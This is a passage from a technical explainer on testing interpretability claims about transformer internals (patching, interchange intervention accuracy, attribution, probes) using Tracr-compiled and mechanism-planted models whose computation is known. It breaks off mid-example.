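# Testing claims about what a transformer's internal states represent, using models whose mechanism is known

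## Encoded variables, routing signals and the methods that look for them

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind current large language models. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), holds a long list of numbers for each token, revises those lists layer by layer, and uses the last list to make a prediction. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out what the network computes with those numbers. Many of its findings are content claims, meaning claims that a particular internal state of the network encodes a particular variable, such as the grammatical number of a subject or the answer to a question.

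Claims about what an internal state represents matter because a model's behaviour alone often doesn't show what caused it. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses a request. The refusal may have been caused by an internal concept of toxicity or by the mere mention of a demographic group. A refusal based on toxicity is much more likely to generalise to new cases.

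To test a claim about what a state contains, researchers usually change the state and check whether the model's answer changes with it. But a state can change the answer without containing it. For example, the shelf number in a library catalogue determines which book a reader takes home, but contains none of the book's text. Nobody knows the true mechanism of an ordinary language model, so nobody can count how often researchers mistake a state that only selects the answer for one that contains it. They can count these errors in models whose mechanism is at least partly known beforehand. These include transformers with weights computed from a program, transformers trained to carry a planted mechanism, and small models trained on fully specified tasks.

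### Where a head reads and what it reads

At each token position, a transformer maintains one vector, the residual stream. It starts as the embedding, the vector that stands for the token, and every layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers exchange information through it. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so layers can store different information in different directions. This information stays in the residual stream until a later layer removes it. A state therefore usually holds much besides the variable that a content claim names, including information that may have no further use.

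Attention heads move information between positions. (Layers also contain multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, which process each position on its own.) Write x(i) for the residual stream at position i. A head first computes a query, a key and a value from these vectors, with three learned matrices:

q(i) = W_Q x(i),  k(j) = W_K x(j),  v(j) = W_V x(j)

It then compares the query at position i with the key at each position j, and turns the scores into weights:

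A(i, j) = softmax over j of q(i) · k(j)

The softmax makes all weights positive and makes them sum to 1, so A(i, j) is the share of its attention that position i gives to position j. Finally the head adds to the residual stream at position i the weighted sum of the values, multiplied by an output matrix:

h(i) = W_O Σⱼ A(i, j) v(j)

Queries and keys determine where the head reads, while values and the output matrix determine what it carries over. Elhage and colleagues call the two "completely separable". In the formulas, queries and keys affect the output only through A. A change in q(i) alone can therefore shift attention from one token to another and replace the head's entire output, without any change to the value vectors.

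### Mediators, encoded variables and routing signals

A mediator is any internal state through which a change of input affects the output. It can be a neuron, an attention head, a layer or a direction in a layer's activation space. An encoded variable is a quantity whose value a state holds and passes on to later computation. A routing signal is a state that determines where the network reads information from, or sends it to, without holding the information itself. Some papers call it a pointer or an address. Encoded variables and routing signals are both mediators, so proving that a state is a mediator does not settle a claim about what it represents.

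Other researchers have described the same gap. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates causal relevance from causal role, since an intervention can establish that a component matters while leaving open several accounts of what it does. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes a pointer-and-payload mechanism in language models and notes that coarse mediation experiments trace where information flows but don't identify what the information is.

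Whether a vector encodes a variable or acts as a routing signal depends on which variable is meant. A query vector can encode what the head matches on, just as a shelf number encodes a location. With respect to the content that the head fetches, the query vector is a routing signal, and it would be a mistake to claim that it encodes that content.

### Activation patching on a lookup task

Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, is the most direct test of whether a state is a mediator. The researcher runs the model on a base input, replaces one internal state with the value it takes on a donor input (some papers say "source"), and lets the rest of the computation continue. With s for the state and m for some measure of the output, such as the difference between the network's scores for two answers, the effect of the patch is

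effect(s) = m(base input, with s set to its donor value) − m(base input)

In causal mediation analysis, this is the indirect effect of the input through s. (Mueller and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, which changes only the sign.) The total effect is the change in m when the donor replaces the whole input.

Patching a large enough part of a model's state easily produces a large effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) points out that patching every position of one layer always gives exactly the total effect, provided the two inputs line up token by token, because everything later depends on the input only through that layer. Such a patch succeeds on any task, so its success doesn't show where the relevant information is. Patching a single position transfers only part of the effect. In one of the paper's examples, two versions of a movie review differ in an adjective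 and a verb. Patching either word alone at layer 2 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, moved the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer.

A hypothetical lookup task, with invented numbers, shows that even a well-localised patch can leave questions unanswered. A small transformer receives two records and a query. In the base input, the records are A=3 and B=7 and the query is A, so the answer is 3. One attention head performs the lookup. Its query vector at the last position, called the "query state" from here on, holds the letter A. The key at each record holds that record's letter, and the value holds its digit. The head matches the letter and copies the digit to the last position, and the network outputs it.

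Suppose a researcher suspects that the query state encodes the answer, and picks a donor input with the same records but query B, whose answer is 7. Patching the query state makes the head attend to record B, so the output becomes 7. Patching the head's output copies in the donor's digit, which is also 7. Because both patches produce the same answer, the results can't show which state holds a digit and which only determines where the head attends.

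A donor with different records distinguishes the effect of patching the query state from that of patching the head output. Suppose the donor's records are A=5 and B=9 and its query is B, so its answer is 9. If we patch in the donor's query state, the head again reads record B, but from the base input, so the output is 7. If we patch in the donor's head output instead, the output is 9.

| Donor input | Donor's own answer | Output after patching the query state | Output after patching the head output |
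|---|---|---|---|
| A=3, B=7, query B | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| A=5, B=9, query B | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| A=5, B=9, query A | 5 | 3 | 5 |

In the last row, the donor differs from the base only in its records. Patching the query state has no effect, while patching the head output still transfers the donor's digit. The middle row is the most informative because the 7 is neither the base's answer nor the donor's, and a patch that had only damaged the computation would not be expected to produce it.

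Trained networks show the same separation, though less cleanly. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, studied looped transformers, which apply the same layers several times, on a task that involved following the edges of a graph. In the donor run, the network was at node C, and C led to D. In the base run, it was at A, A led to B, and C led to E. Patching the donor's attention weights into the base run should make the network look up C in the base graph and answer E, which it did in 77.8% of cases. Patching in the head's output from the donor run should make it give the donor's answer, D, which it did in 80.9%. For Ouro-2.6B, a looped language model tested on tracking who held a letter after a series of transfers, the corresponding figures were 71.1% and 93.8%.

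Wu and colleagues patched the attention weights, one step after the query state of the lookup example. In the graph models, they patched only one selected head and kept only cases in which the network's readouts were correct before the patch. Some cases that missed the prediction may therefore reflect routing through other heads, though the percentages alone do not establish that.

The choice of donor can also serve as a control. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) studies a circuit, the subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a task. It patches head outputs from a donor that follows the same rule with entirely different tokens, so any remaining effect must come from content that does not depend on the tokens. It also patches an equal number of random heads from outside the circuit, and attributes an effect to the circuit only if the properly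 matched donor produces a larger effect than both controls.

### Scoring a hypothesis with interchange intervention accuracy

Patching becomes a test of a content claim once the researcher writes down a program and says which of its variables the state is supposed to hold. The researcher then makes each swap twice, once in the network and once in the program, and compares the results. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps on which they agree. Over N pairs of base and donor,

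IIA = (1/N) Σₙ 1[network's output after swap n = program's output after swap n]

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, give the general definition, which covers swaps from several donors at once.

Two programs offer different accounts of the query state in the lookup example. In the "answer program", the state holds the answer, so a swap should produce the donor's answer. In the "letter program", it holds the letter to look up, so a swap should produce whatever the base input records under the donor's letter. For the donor with the old records, both programs predict 7, and both score 100%. For the donor with new records and query B, the answer program predicts 9 and the letter program predicts 7. The network outputs 7.

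A false claim's score thus depends on the mix of pairs. Suppose the donor's query differs from the base's in all of 100 pairs, and the donor has the same records as the base in 80 of them and fresh random digits in the other 20. The answer program agrees with the network on all 80, and on about 2 of the other 20, where the donor happens to have the same digit as the base under the letter in question. Its IIA is about 82%, even though the claim behind it is false. As Geiger and colleagues observe, if base and donor are always the same input, IIA is by definition the network's ordinary accuracy, and every program that computes the right function gets the same score.

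IIA also ignores magnitude. Tanyel and Ayvaz count a pair as a success when the patched network ranks the donor's answer above the base's, by any margin. This hides part of what happens under distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that learns which directions of a state to patch so that the output follows a hypothesised variable.

### Attribution and the saturated head

Exhaustive patching is expensive, because every state needs its own run of the model. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a large language model. Attribution replaces the run with an estimate from gradients. It multiplies the difference between the donor's and the base's state by the slope of the output measure at the base:

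estimated effect(s) = (s(donor) − s(base)) · ∂m/∂s, evaluated on the base input

Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every state in the model. The estimate is good wherever the output is roughly linear in the state. In the lookup example, it is exact for the head output if one treats the output as a number. The donor with new records and query B changes the copied digit from 3 to 9, and the slope is 1, so the estimated effect is 6, which matches the true effect.

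The query state is another matter. Let g be the score of record A minus the score of record B, up to a scale factor. With only two records the softmax reduces to a sigmoid, the S-shaped function sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose that record A receives the attention weight

p = sigmoid(10g)

and record B the rest. The output is then y = 3p + 7(1 − p) = 7 − 4p. On the base input g is +1, p is 0.99995 and y is almost exactly 3. The donor's query state moves g to −1, which brings p down to 0.00005 and y up to almost exactly 7. The true change is about 4.

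The attribution estimate is the slope at the base, dy/dg = −40 p(1 − p), or about −0.0018, multiplied by the change in g, −2, which gives about 0.004. This understates the effect of the router by a factor of roughly 1,100. Someone ranking the two states by attribution would put the head output at 6 and the query state at 0.004, and would probably drop the query state from the circuit.

Attribution misses the change because the sigmoid is saturated. Nearly all the attention sits on one token, where the curve is flat. With a gentler curve, p = sigmoid(g), the same calculation would give an estimate of 1.57 against a true change of 1.85, which is tolerable. So attribution is least accurate where routing is sharpest. The estimate can also be too large. The slope of the steep curve at the halfway point, g = 0, would give 20 instead of 4.

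Kramár and colleagues found this failure in practice. In Pythia-12B, an open language model, they compared each state's rank under attribution with its rank under real patching. Attribution ranked many states with large true effects far too low, especially queries and keys, and patching many of these queries and keys changed the attention weights a great deal. They correct the problem by recomputing the softmax with the donor's query and using gradients only from the attention weights onward. In the lookup example, that means multiplying the change in p, about −1, by the slope of y with respect to p, −4, which gives the correct value of 4. For all queries and keys together, the correction takes less compute than two additional forward passes.

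They also describe a failure caused by cancellation rather than saturation. A state may affect the output both directly and through later layers, with opposite signs. When the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating one can remove most of the estimated net effect.

### What a linear probe can and cannot read

A linear probe is a linear model trained to read a variable from frozen internal states. Given states s(n) and the known values y(n) of the variable, the researcher chooses weights w and an offset b so as to minimise

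Σₙ (y(n) − w · s(n) − b)²

and then measures on new data how well the prediction ŷ(n) = w · s(n) + b does:

R² = 1 − Σₙ (y(n) − ŷ(n))² / Σₙ (y(n) − ȳ)²

Here ȳ is the mean of y. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the mean. For categories, researchers use logistic regression and report accuracy. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) uses a penalised linear regression to predict how deeply the brackets nest and a logistic regression to predict which bracket is on top of the stack.

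These formulas don't include what the network does after the probed state, so a probe measures availability, and only on a particular set of inputs. In the lookup example, suppose the records are A=3 and B=7 in every input and only the query varies. The query state holds a letter, but in this dataset the letter determines the answer. The probe fits "3, plus 4 if the letter is B" and reaches an R² of 1, so it appears to decode the answer from a state that contains no digit. If both digits are instead drawn at random for every input, the letter is unrelated to the answer and R² drops to about 0. A probe on the head output decodes the answer correctly in both datasets.

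Real datasets often lie between these extremes, where the result is harder to interpret. If record A always has a digit from 0 to 4 and record B always has one from 5 to 9, the letter alone predicts the answer with an R² of 0.76, which many readers would take as decent evidence that the answer is encoded.

Researchers therefore often follow a probe with an intervention on what it found. The bracket-sequence experiments removed the probe's directions from the state, s′ = s − Ps, where P projects onto those directions, and checked whether behaviour suffered. This can show that the model uses those directions, which a probe alone cannot, but it does not show that the state encodes what the probe decodes. In the lookup example with fixed records, the answer is perfectly decodable from the query state, although the state does not encode it. Removing the decoded direction, which is the letter direction,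 still destroys the answer, because the score gap falls to 0, the head splits its attention evenly between the records, and the output is 5, which is wrong for either query.

Probes and interventions can also give conflicting results. If two coordinates of a state rise and fall together in the data but only one affects the output, the other predicts the output just as well, yet editing it alone does not change the output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) exactly decomposes this kind of gap between probe and intervention results under stated assumptions. For an edit along the direction that the probe reads, one term of the decomposition has the form of omitted-variable bias, the error in a regression that leaves out a correlated cause.

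Untrained networks are another useful comparison, because a network with random weights already preserves much of its input. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) trained a transformer to compute ⌊N/B^D⌋ mod B from the numbers N, B and D, which gives one digit of N written in base B. Probes recovered the intermediate quantity N/B^D from the trained transformer with a mean R² of 0.96, but the same probes applied at initialisation showed that this quantity was already partly accessible before training.

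### Three grades of ground truth

Researchers can tell that a method has identified the wrong variable only if they know the correct one. How much they can know about the right variable depends on the model.

Compiled transformers offer the most complete knowledge of a model's mechanism because their weights come from a program instead of from training. The researcher knows every variable, where the network stores it and which later step uses it. The researcher can therefore determine whether each claim about the model's content is true or false, and count a method's false alarms as well as its misses. The lookup head above belongs in this category because the example specifies what its query, key and value vectors hold.

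Geiger and colleagues work through an example with a small feed-forward network rather than a transformer. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the output is True if both pairs match or neither does. They set the weights by hand so that four hidden neurons track whether the left pair matches and four others track whether the right pair does. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of a base with one donor and 531,441 of a base with two. The program and the network agreed on all of these interventions. However, hand-set weights may be tidier than trained ones, so a method that works on them may do worse elsewhere.

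A network with a planted mechanism learns its weights, but training forces a known computation into chosen components. The researcher knows what those components hold, to the extent that the training worked, and can check this with IIA. The researcher doesn't know what the other components hold. If a method identifies a component outside the planted set, the result may be wrong, or the component may hold something real that training put there unintentionally.

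A specified task alone gives the least information about a network's mechanism. The researcher knows the correct output for every input, as with the digit task of *Represented Is Not Computed*, but has to infer how the network produces it. When Geiger and colleagues trained their shape-matching network instead of setting its weights, they could not tell from the weights whether it implemented the same program. They needed DAS to find rotated coordinates in which the program fitted.

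Networks can also solve the same task in different ways. A transformer could do the lookup task by copying both digits to the last position, each in its own direction, and having a later MLP select one according to the letter stored there. On ordinary inputs, its outputs would match those of the network described earlier. But if a researcher replaces its head output with that of the donor with A=5, B=9 and query B, the MLP will select between 5 and 9 using the base's letter, A, so the network will output 5 where the earlier one outputs 9. A researcher who knows only the task cannot predict which result to expect, and has to establish the mechanism with the same methods whose reliability is in question.

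## Transformers compiled from programs

Compilation avoids this circularity, because the researcher writes the mechanism down as a program before the network exists.

### Select and aggregate

Most compiled transformers start as programs in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). A RASP variable is a sequence with one value for each input token. A program starts with two variables, the tokens and their position indices, and builds everything else from them. An elementwise operation works on each position separately, as an MLP does. For example, it can record whether each token is an "x".

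To move information between positions, a program needs two operations, select and aggregate. Select takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a condition, and returns a table with an entry for every pair of positions:

S(i, j) = 1 if the condition holds between key j and query i, and 0 otherwise

Aggregate takes this table and a sequence of values, and averages the values that each row selects:

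aggregate(S, v)(i) = Σⱼ S(i, j) v(j) / Σⱼ S(i, j)

Weiss and colleagues give an example with the keys 0, 1 and 2, the queries 1, 2 and 3, and the condition "key < query". The query 1 selects one key, the query 2 selects two, and the query 3 selects all three, so averaging the selected values turns 10, 20 and 30 into 10, 15 and 20.

In an attention head, the queries and keys implement RASP's select operation, and the weighted sum of values implements its aggregate operation. A RASP program names the inputs to the two operations separately, so a reader can see which variables only determine where a head attends and which ones it copies.

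Weiss and colleagues worked out how many layers and heads each program needs, but did not calculate full sets of weights. Instead, they trained ordinary transformers of the predicted sizes on eight tasks. Accuracy exceeded 99.5% on seven tasks, but the learned attention patterns fully matched the program's on only one, counting how often each token occurs in an input with a start token. On sorting, networks did about as well with one layer fewer than the program needs, apparently because they counted the tokens of each kind instead of comparing them.

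### From program to weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, an open-source compiler that turns programs into transformer weights. Tracr first represents the program as a graph and lists every value each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and maximum input length are finite. It then converts each operation into an attention head or an MLP and assigns these to layers so that every variable is computed before another operation uses it. Finally, it reserves directions in the residual stream for each variable and writes out the weight matrices.

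Tracr assigns n directions to a categorical variable with n possible values. The current value is one-hot encoded, with a 1 in the matching direction and a 0 in the others. A numerical variable gets a single direction, and its value is the distance along that direction. Tracr never reuses a direction, even after the last operation that needs the variable.

Elementwise operations become MLPs. With categorical inputs and outputs, the MLP is a lookup table. With numerical ones, it divides the input range into small intervals and outputs a fixed value for each.

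Tracr compiles a select into the query and key matrices. The score q(i) · k(j) depends on these matrices only through their product, W_Qᵀ W_K. Since keys and queries are one-hot, Tracr can fill this product with the truth table of the condition, with a 1 for each pair of values that satisfies it and a 0 for every other pair. It then multiplies the table by 100, so selected tokens score 100 and the rest score 0. After the softmax, the selected tokens share the attention equally and the others get almost none. Because softmax weights always sum to 1, a row that selects nothing would still spread its attention over unselected tokens. Tracr therefore puts a start token in front of every input and gives it a score of 50, so that it receives almost all the attention when no other token is selected and almost none otherwise.

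The aggregate becomes the value and output matrices. They copy from the directions of the averaged variable to the directions reserved for the result.

This construction limits what one head can do. Suppose a program should select tokens that meet condition A or condition B. Adding the two truth tables gives a score of 200 to tokens that meet both conditions and 100 to tokens that meet only one, so the softmax sends almost all attention to the tokens with 200. Lindner and colleagues prove that, except in some very restricted cases, no attention matrix over separately stored variables implements "or" correctly. Tracr rejects such combinations, so the programmer has to merge the variables beforehand. Tracr also leaves out layer normalisation, the rescaling that ordinary transformers apply to the residual stream.

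### A fraction computed step by step

Lindner and colleagues use a three-line program, frac_prevs, as their main example. It computes, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that equal "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The compiled network has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve of them hold the input embedding, and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. The network has two attention layers and two MLPs, but only the first MLP and the second attention layer do anything. The MLP reads the token and writes is_x. The attention head then averages is_x over the current and all earlier positions. On the input "x a c x", with positions counted from 1, this gives:

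| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions that the head reads | 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 4 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

At position 3, the scores are 100 for positions 1 to 3, 50 for the start token and 0 for position 4. The start token gets about 6 × 10⁻²³ of the attention, and the output is (1 + 0 + 0)/3.

The position index enters this head only through its queries and keys. With respect to the fraction it is a pure routing signal, and the is_x flag is the encoded content. Because the weights are known, the result of any patch follows by arithmetic:

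| State replaced in "x a c x" | Replacement taken from | Donor's answer there | New output at position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head's query at position 3 | "a a a a", position 3 | 0 | 1/3 (unchanged) |
| Head's query at position 3 | "a a a a", position 1 | 0 | 1 |
| is_x at position 2 | "x x x x", position 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Head's output at position 3 | "a a a a", position 1 | 0 | 0 |

The query from position 1 makes the head attend only to position 1. The base input has an "x" there, so the output is 1. If the query encoded the fraction, the output would have been 0, the same as for the donor input, which contains no "x".

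Patching the query from position 3 of the donor has no effect, because the query depends only on the position. Researchers usually patch between matching positions, so on this network they would conclude that the query doesn't matter.

As in the lookup example, attribution overestimates one effect and underestimates another. Giving position 3 the query from position 1 raises the output by 2/3. The new query lowers two of the three selected scores by 100 each, and the output's slope with respect to each score is −1/9. The estimated effect is therefore 200/9, or about 22, although the output cannot exceed 1. The reverse patch, which gives position 1 the query from position 3, lowers the output by 2/3, but the estimate is practically 0 because the softmax is saturated at position 1.

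### What the compiler's labels settle

Tracr labels every direction with the variable that direction is reserved for, so a researcher can use the label to check a claim that a direction holds the variable is_x. Lindner and colleagues note that other researchers had already used Tracr models to evaluate an automatic circuit discovery method.

The labels also separate variables that look alike in limited data. At position 3, the number of x's so far is always three times frac_prevs, so a probe trained only at that position decodes both equally well. The program specifies that the head writes the fraction, and patching across positions supports this. On "x a c x", the head's output at position 2 is 1/2, and patching it into position 3 makes the network output 1/2 there. If the head wrote the count, which is 1 at both positions, the output would stay at 1/3.

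Even when the labels are known, a claim about what a state represents has to name a layer as well as a direction. After the first MLP, the direction for the token "x" and the direction for is_x carry the same information, so a probe succeeds on either. Later computation uses only is_x, so patching the token direction at that point has no effect. Patching the token direction before the MLP can affect the output, because the MLP computes is_x from it.

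The labels also apply to only one program, and another program may compute the same function. Lžičař (2026), in *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, compiled two Tracr programs for the rule "the previous token is a and the current token is b", one direct and one in smaller steps. Their outputs matched at all 98 positions in the 30 possible inputs, which were strings of one to four tokens over two letters. Lžičař then removed the pair of directions that the compiler had assigned to an intermediate variable, recorded how the outputs changed, and checked which pairs of directions could account for the change. Each candidate pair had two adjustable strengths, fitted on three quarters of the strings and tested on the rest.

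The compiler's own pair of directions left practically no error. Other labelled pairs left a relative error of at least 0.67, and the best of 500 random pairs left between 0.009 and 0.058, depending on the variable. It is unsurprising that the compiler's pair did best, because the change to be explained came from removing that pair. The negative controls are more informative. At the final output of either program, all 500 random pairs did as well as the compiler's. The compiler's pair also lost its advantage for three of the four intermediate variables when the test allowed the two directions of a candidate to mix freely. An intervention test can therefore fail to distinguish the right directions from wrong ones even when the right ones are known, depending on where it intervenes and how freely it lets a candidate's directions mix.

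### Compression and superposed variables

Learned networks appear to represent more variables than their residual stream has dimensions, so some variables must share directions, an arrangement called superposition. Lindner and colleagues induced superposition in compiled models by compressing them into fewer dimensions. They froze the models' existing weights and trained a single matrix that compresses everything the layers write to the residual stream. The matrix's transpose expands the stream again when a layer reads from it. The training loss combined the error in the final output with the difference between the compressed and original models' outputs at every layer.

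The frac_prevs model still worked almost perfectly when compressed from 14 dimensions to 6. At 8 dimensions, the token "x", is_x and frac_prevs mostly had their own dimensions, and the model had discarded the tokens "a", "b" and "c", which the task doesn't need. The position indices, which only determine where the head attends, overlapped with one another. The directions for the token "x" and is_x also partly overlapped, which Lindner and colleagues attribute to the information they share. A patch along one would therefore also affect the other. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the states vary most, did not single out the variables the task needs.

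A second program, sort_unique, sorts a list of numbers without duplicates. For each number, it counts how many others are smaller, which gives the number's place in the sorted list, and stores that place in a variable called target_pos. A second attention head uses target_pos as its key to move each number to its place, so target_pos is a routing signal for the numbers. Suppose the base input is "3 1 2" and the donor is "5 7 9", which is already in order. If we patch in all of the donor's places, the head leaves the base's numbers where they are, so the output is "3 1 2", which is not the sorted version of either list.

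After compression, the sorting model was still almost always right, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. Lindner and colleagues traced the gap to the target_pos variable. The compiled model has one direction for each possible place, whereas the compressed model seemed to encode the place as a number along a single direction. Gradient descent had changed how the model stores the variable, although it could adjust only one matrix and the loss penalised such changes. It would still be true that the compressed model's state holds the target place, but claims about which directions stand for which place would be false, and anyone who graded them by the compiler's labels would mark them correct.

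### A collection of programs, and attempts to recover them

Testing an interpretability method properly takes many models, but RASP programs are laborious to write. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) assembled 121 programs and their compiled transformers in *TracrBench*. They had GPT-4 attempt all the programs, kept the 49 it got right and wrote the rest by hand. Most programs use about six RASP functions, the longest uses 43, and the largest transformer has 2.7 million parameters.

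Every program had to run without errors, match an equivalent Python function on 1,000 inputs, pass Tracr's validator and compile to weights. The compiled transformer then had to produce matching outputs on the same 1,000 inputs. This last check matters for using the program as ground truth, because Tracr does not translate every valid RASP program into an equivalent network.

Thurnherr and Scheurer also measured how well language models write RASP. With 20 example programs in the prompt and five attempts per task, GPT-4-turbo solved 57 of 101 test programs, compared with a 96% success rate when it wrote the same algorithms in Python. It solved mostly short programs, and its score weighted by the number of RASP functions was 0.29 out of 1. These results are from 2024, and current models may well do better.

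The reverse task is to recover the program from the weights. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated about 533,000 random programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled them, and trained a transformer to translate weight matrices back into RASP. They tested it on 1,000 further programs:

| Measure | Each token predicted after the correct preceding code | Each token predicted after the model's own code |
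|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original program | 30% | 26% |
| Same outputs as the original program | 41% | 73% |
| Compiles without errors | 60% | 91% |

Only the right-hand column describes real use, where the correct code is unavailable. The gap between 73% and 26% matters for claims about what internal states represent, because a program with the right outputs may still contain the wrong variables. Some differences are harmless. In one case, the decompiler produced the absolute value of a number where the original replaced negative numbers with 0, which made no difference because the number could never be negative. Thurnherr and Riesen also suspect that different programs sometimes compile to the same weights. Then no decompiler could identify the original program, and the choice between the programs' variables would make no difference to the network.

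The decompiler has about a thousand times as many parameters as the transformers it decompiles, and Thurnherr and Riesen point out that weights from ordinary training look very different from those it was trained on. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, worked directly on trained networks. They translated small GPT-2-style transformers into programs in a RASP dialect. The translation is exact if layer normalisation can be replaced by a linear operation, but the program is enormous because it has a variable for every path through the network. They therefore pruned it with causal interventions and accepted the pruned program if its predictions matched the network's on at least 90% of inputs.

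The method often produced a short, readable program from networks that also handled inputs longer than those in training, but it failed on networks that didn't. So some trained transformers do work much like RASP programs, at least on algorithmic and formal-language tasks. *Weights to Code* (2026) makes extraction easier by changing the architecture so that its trained parts correspond to RASP operations from the start.

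### Sparse weights and the minimum bar

The main objection to compiled models is that they are too tidy. Most of their weights are zero, each variable has its own directions, and attention is all or nothing. Lindner and colleagues add that the variables line up with the coordinate axes, so one can read them directly from the residual stream. A compiled model also maps an input to a definite answer, while circuits in language models often only make some next tokens more likely and others less likely.

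Larger programs can also require very large models. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024), which tried to build a logic solver with Tracr before introducing its own compiler, points out that each variable holding a position needs as many directions as the input has tokens. The number of weights needed for an operation on two such variables grows with the cube of the input length, so a single operation on a 100-token input needs on the order of a million weights.

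*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) objects to using compiled programs as specifications of what a trained model does, because a program contains whatever its author wrote, which may not be how the trained model works. The sorting networks of Weiss and colleagues support this objection, but it doesn't apply to tests that study the compiled model itself.

Lindner and colleagues concede most of the first objection and recommend treating an evaluation on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". Thurnherr and Scheurer defend this minimum bar on the grounds that a method that can interpret trained weights should also be able to interpret the simpler Tracr weights, though the reverse may not hold. They therefore consider compiled models suitable for testing methods but not for developing them.

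The asymmetry is plausible for patching, which assumes nothing about how the weights were produced. It is less plausible for methods that look for statistical regularities of trained networks, and Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that some methods might rely on features that compiled models lack. For instance, an uncompressed Tracr model has no superposed variables, so if a method for separating them failed there, one could not tell whether the method was bad or the model was unsuitable.

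Some of the tidiness of compiled models is easy to remove. Rotating the residual stream moves the variables off the coordinate axes without changing the computation, but each variable still has directions that no other variable shares. InterpBench goes further and trains new networks to carry out the compiled program with more ordinary weights. This does not always succeed. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied the same training to 30 TracrBench programs and kept the 8 networks that passed a reconstruction check.

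### Compilers since Tracr

Most newer compilers aim for greater expressive power or target existing language models. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) compile programs written in PSL, a language that can express any computation, into transformers that use only discrete attention. Every weight in these networks has a known function, but their architecture is less like that of ordinary language models than Tracr's is.

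*A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) compiles arithmetic circuits into existing language models. Tracr's constructions don't work in these models because they assume MLP biases, absolute positions and a residual stream that isn't rescaled. In current models, normalisation can change the scale of a stored number by a factor of more than 250. To handle this, Sah's circuits store a reference value next to each number. Normalisation multiplies both by the same unknown factor, so the circuit can recover the number from their ratio. On 1,200 problems with six-digit numbers, the modified Granite 4.2 3B and Qwen 3.5 4B reached 99.17% and 100% accuracy. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) builds on two related projects, QwenPU and Qwenputer, which compile a vector processor and a computer into a language model's weights.

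A compiled circuit inside a working language model would be a harder test than a standalone Tracr model, because a method would have to find the circuit among billions of learned weights. But Sah adds dimensions to the residual stream and puts the circuit in them, which makes it easier to isolate than a learned circuit.

Language models can now also write a network's weights without a compiler. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), the models received a game's description and source code and wrote the weights of a network to play it. One such network used only 815 of its 20,486 weights, and its units worked like on/off switches, much as a compiler might have arranged them. The language models' design notes describe what the units should do, but no compiler guarantees that the weights match the notes, so a researcher would have to check the mechanism before using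 it as ground truth.

In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) compiled three programs with Tracr and fine-tuned GPT-2-large until a linear map of its residual stream reproduced the compiled model's residual stream. Test accuracy was 99.9% for checking whether brackets balance, 99.2% for counting a letter and 95.0% for adding two numbers. They could decode the program's variables from the residual stream, and adding noise along those variables' directions did far more damage than adding it along random directions.

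On inputs three times as long as those in training, the bracket checker still scored 98.5%, but the letter counter scored 2.8%. Some of the out-of-distribution tests exceeded what the compiled programs themselves could handle. Even so, Vergara-Browne and Soto conclude that the model probably doesn't represent the same variables on inputs very unlike the training data, so the compiler's labels are reliable only on inputs similar to that data.

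## Transformers trained to carry a planted mechanism

A researcher can plant a program in a network through training rather than by compiling it into weights. The training penalizes the network whenever it responds to a swap differently from the program.

### Training on swaps

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced this method as interchange intervention training (IIT). It turns the paired swaps behind IIA into a training loss. Suppose that a group of neurons H should hold the program's variable V, and write V(d) and H(d) for their values on a donor input d. For each base input b, the loss compares the outputs of program and network after the same swap:

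L_IIT = Σ Loss( program(b, V ← V(d)), network(b, H ← H(d)) ), summed over pairs (b, d)

Because the swapped-in state comes from a run on the donor, the gradient flows back through both runs, and both contribute to the updates of the layers below the swap. If the loss reaches zero, the network's output matches the program's on every swap.

A small example from the same paper shows why correct answers aren't enough. A network with two hidden neurons computes whether two inputs are both true, with 1 for True and 0 for False:

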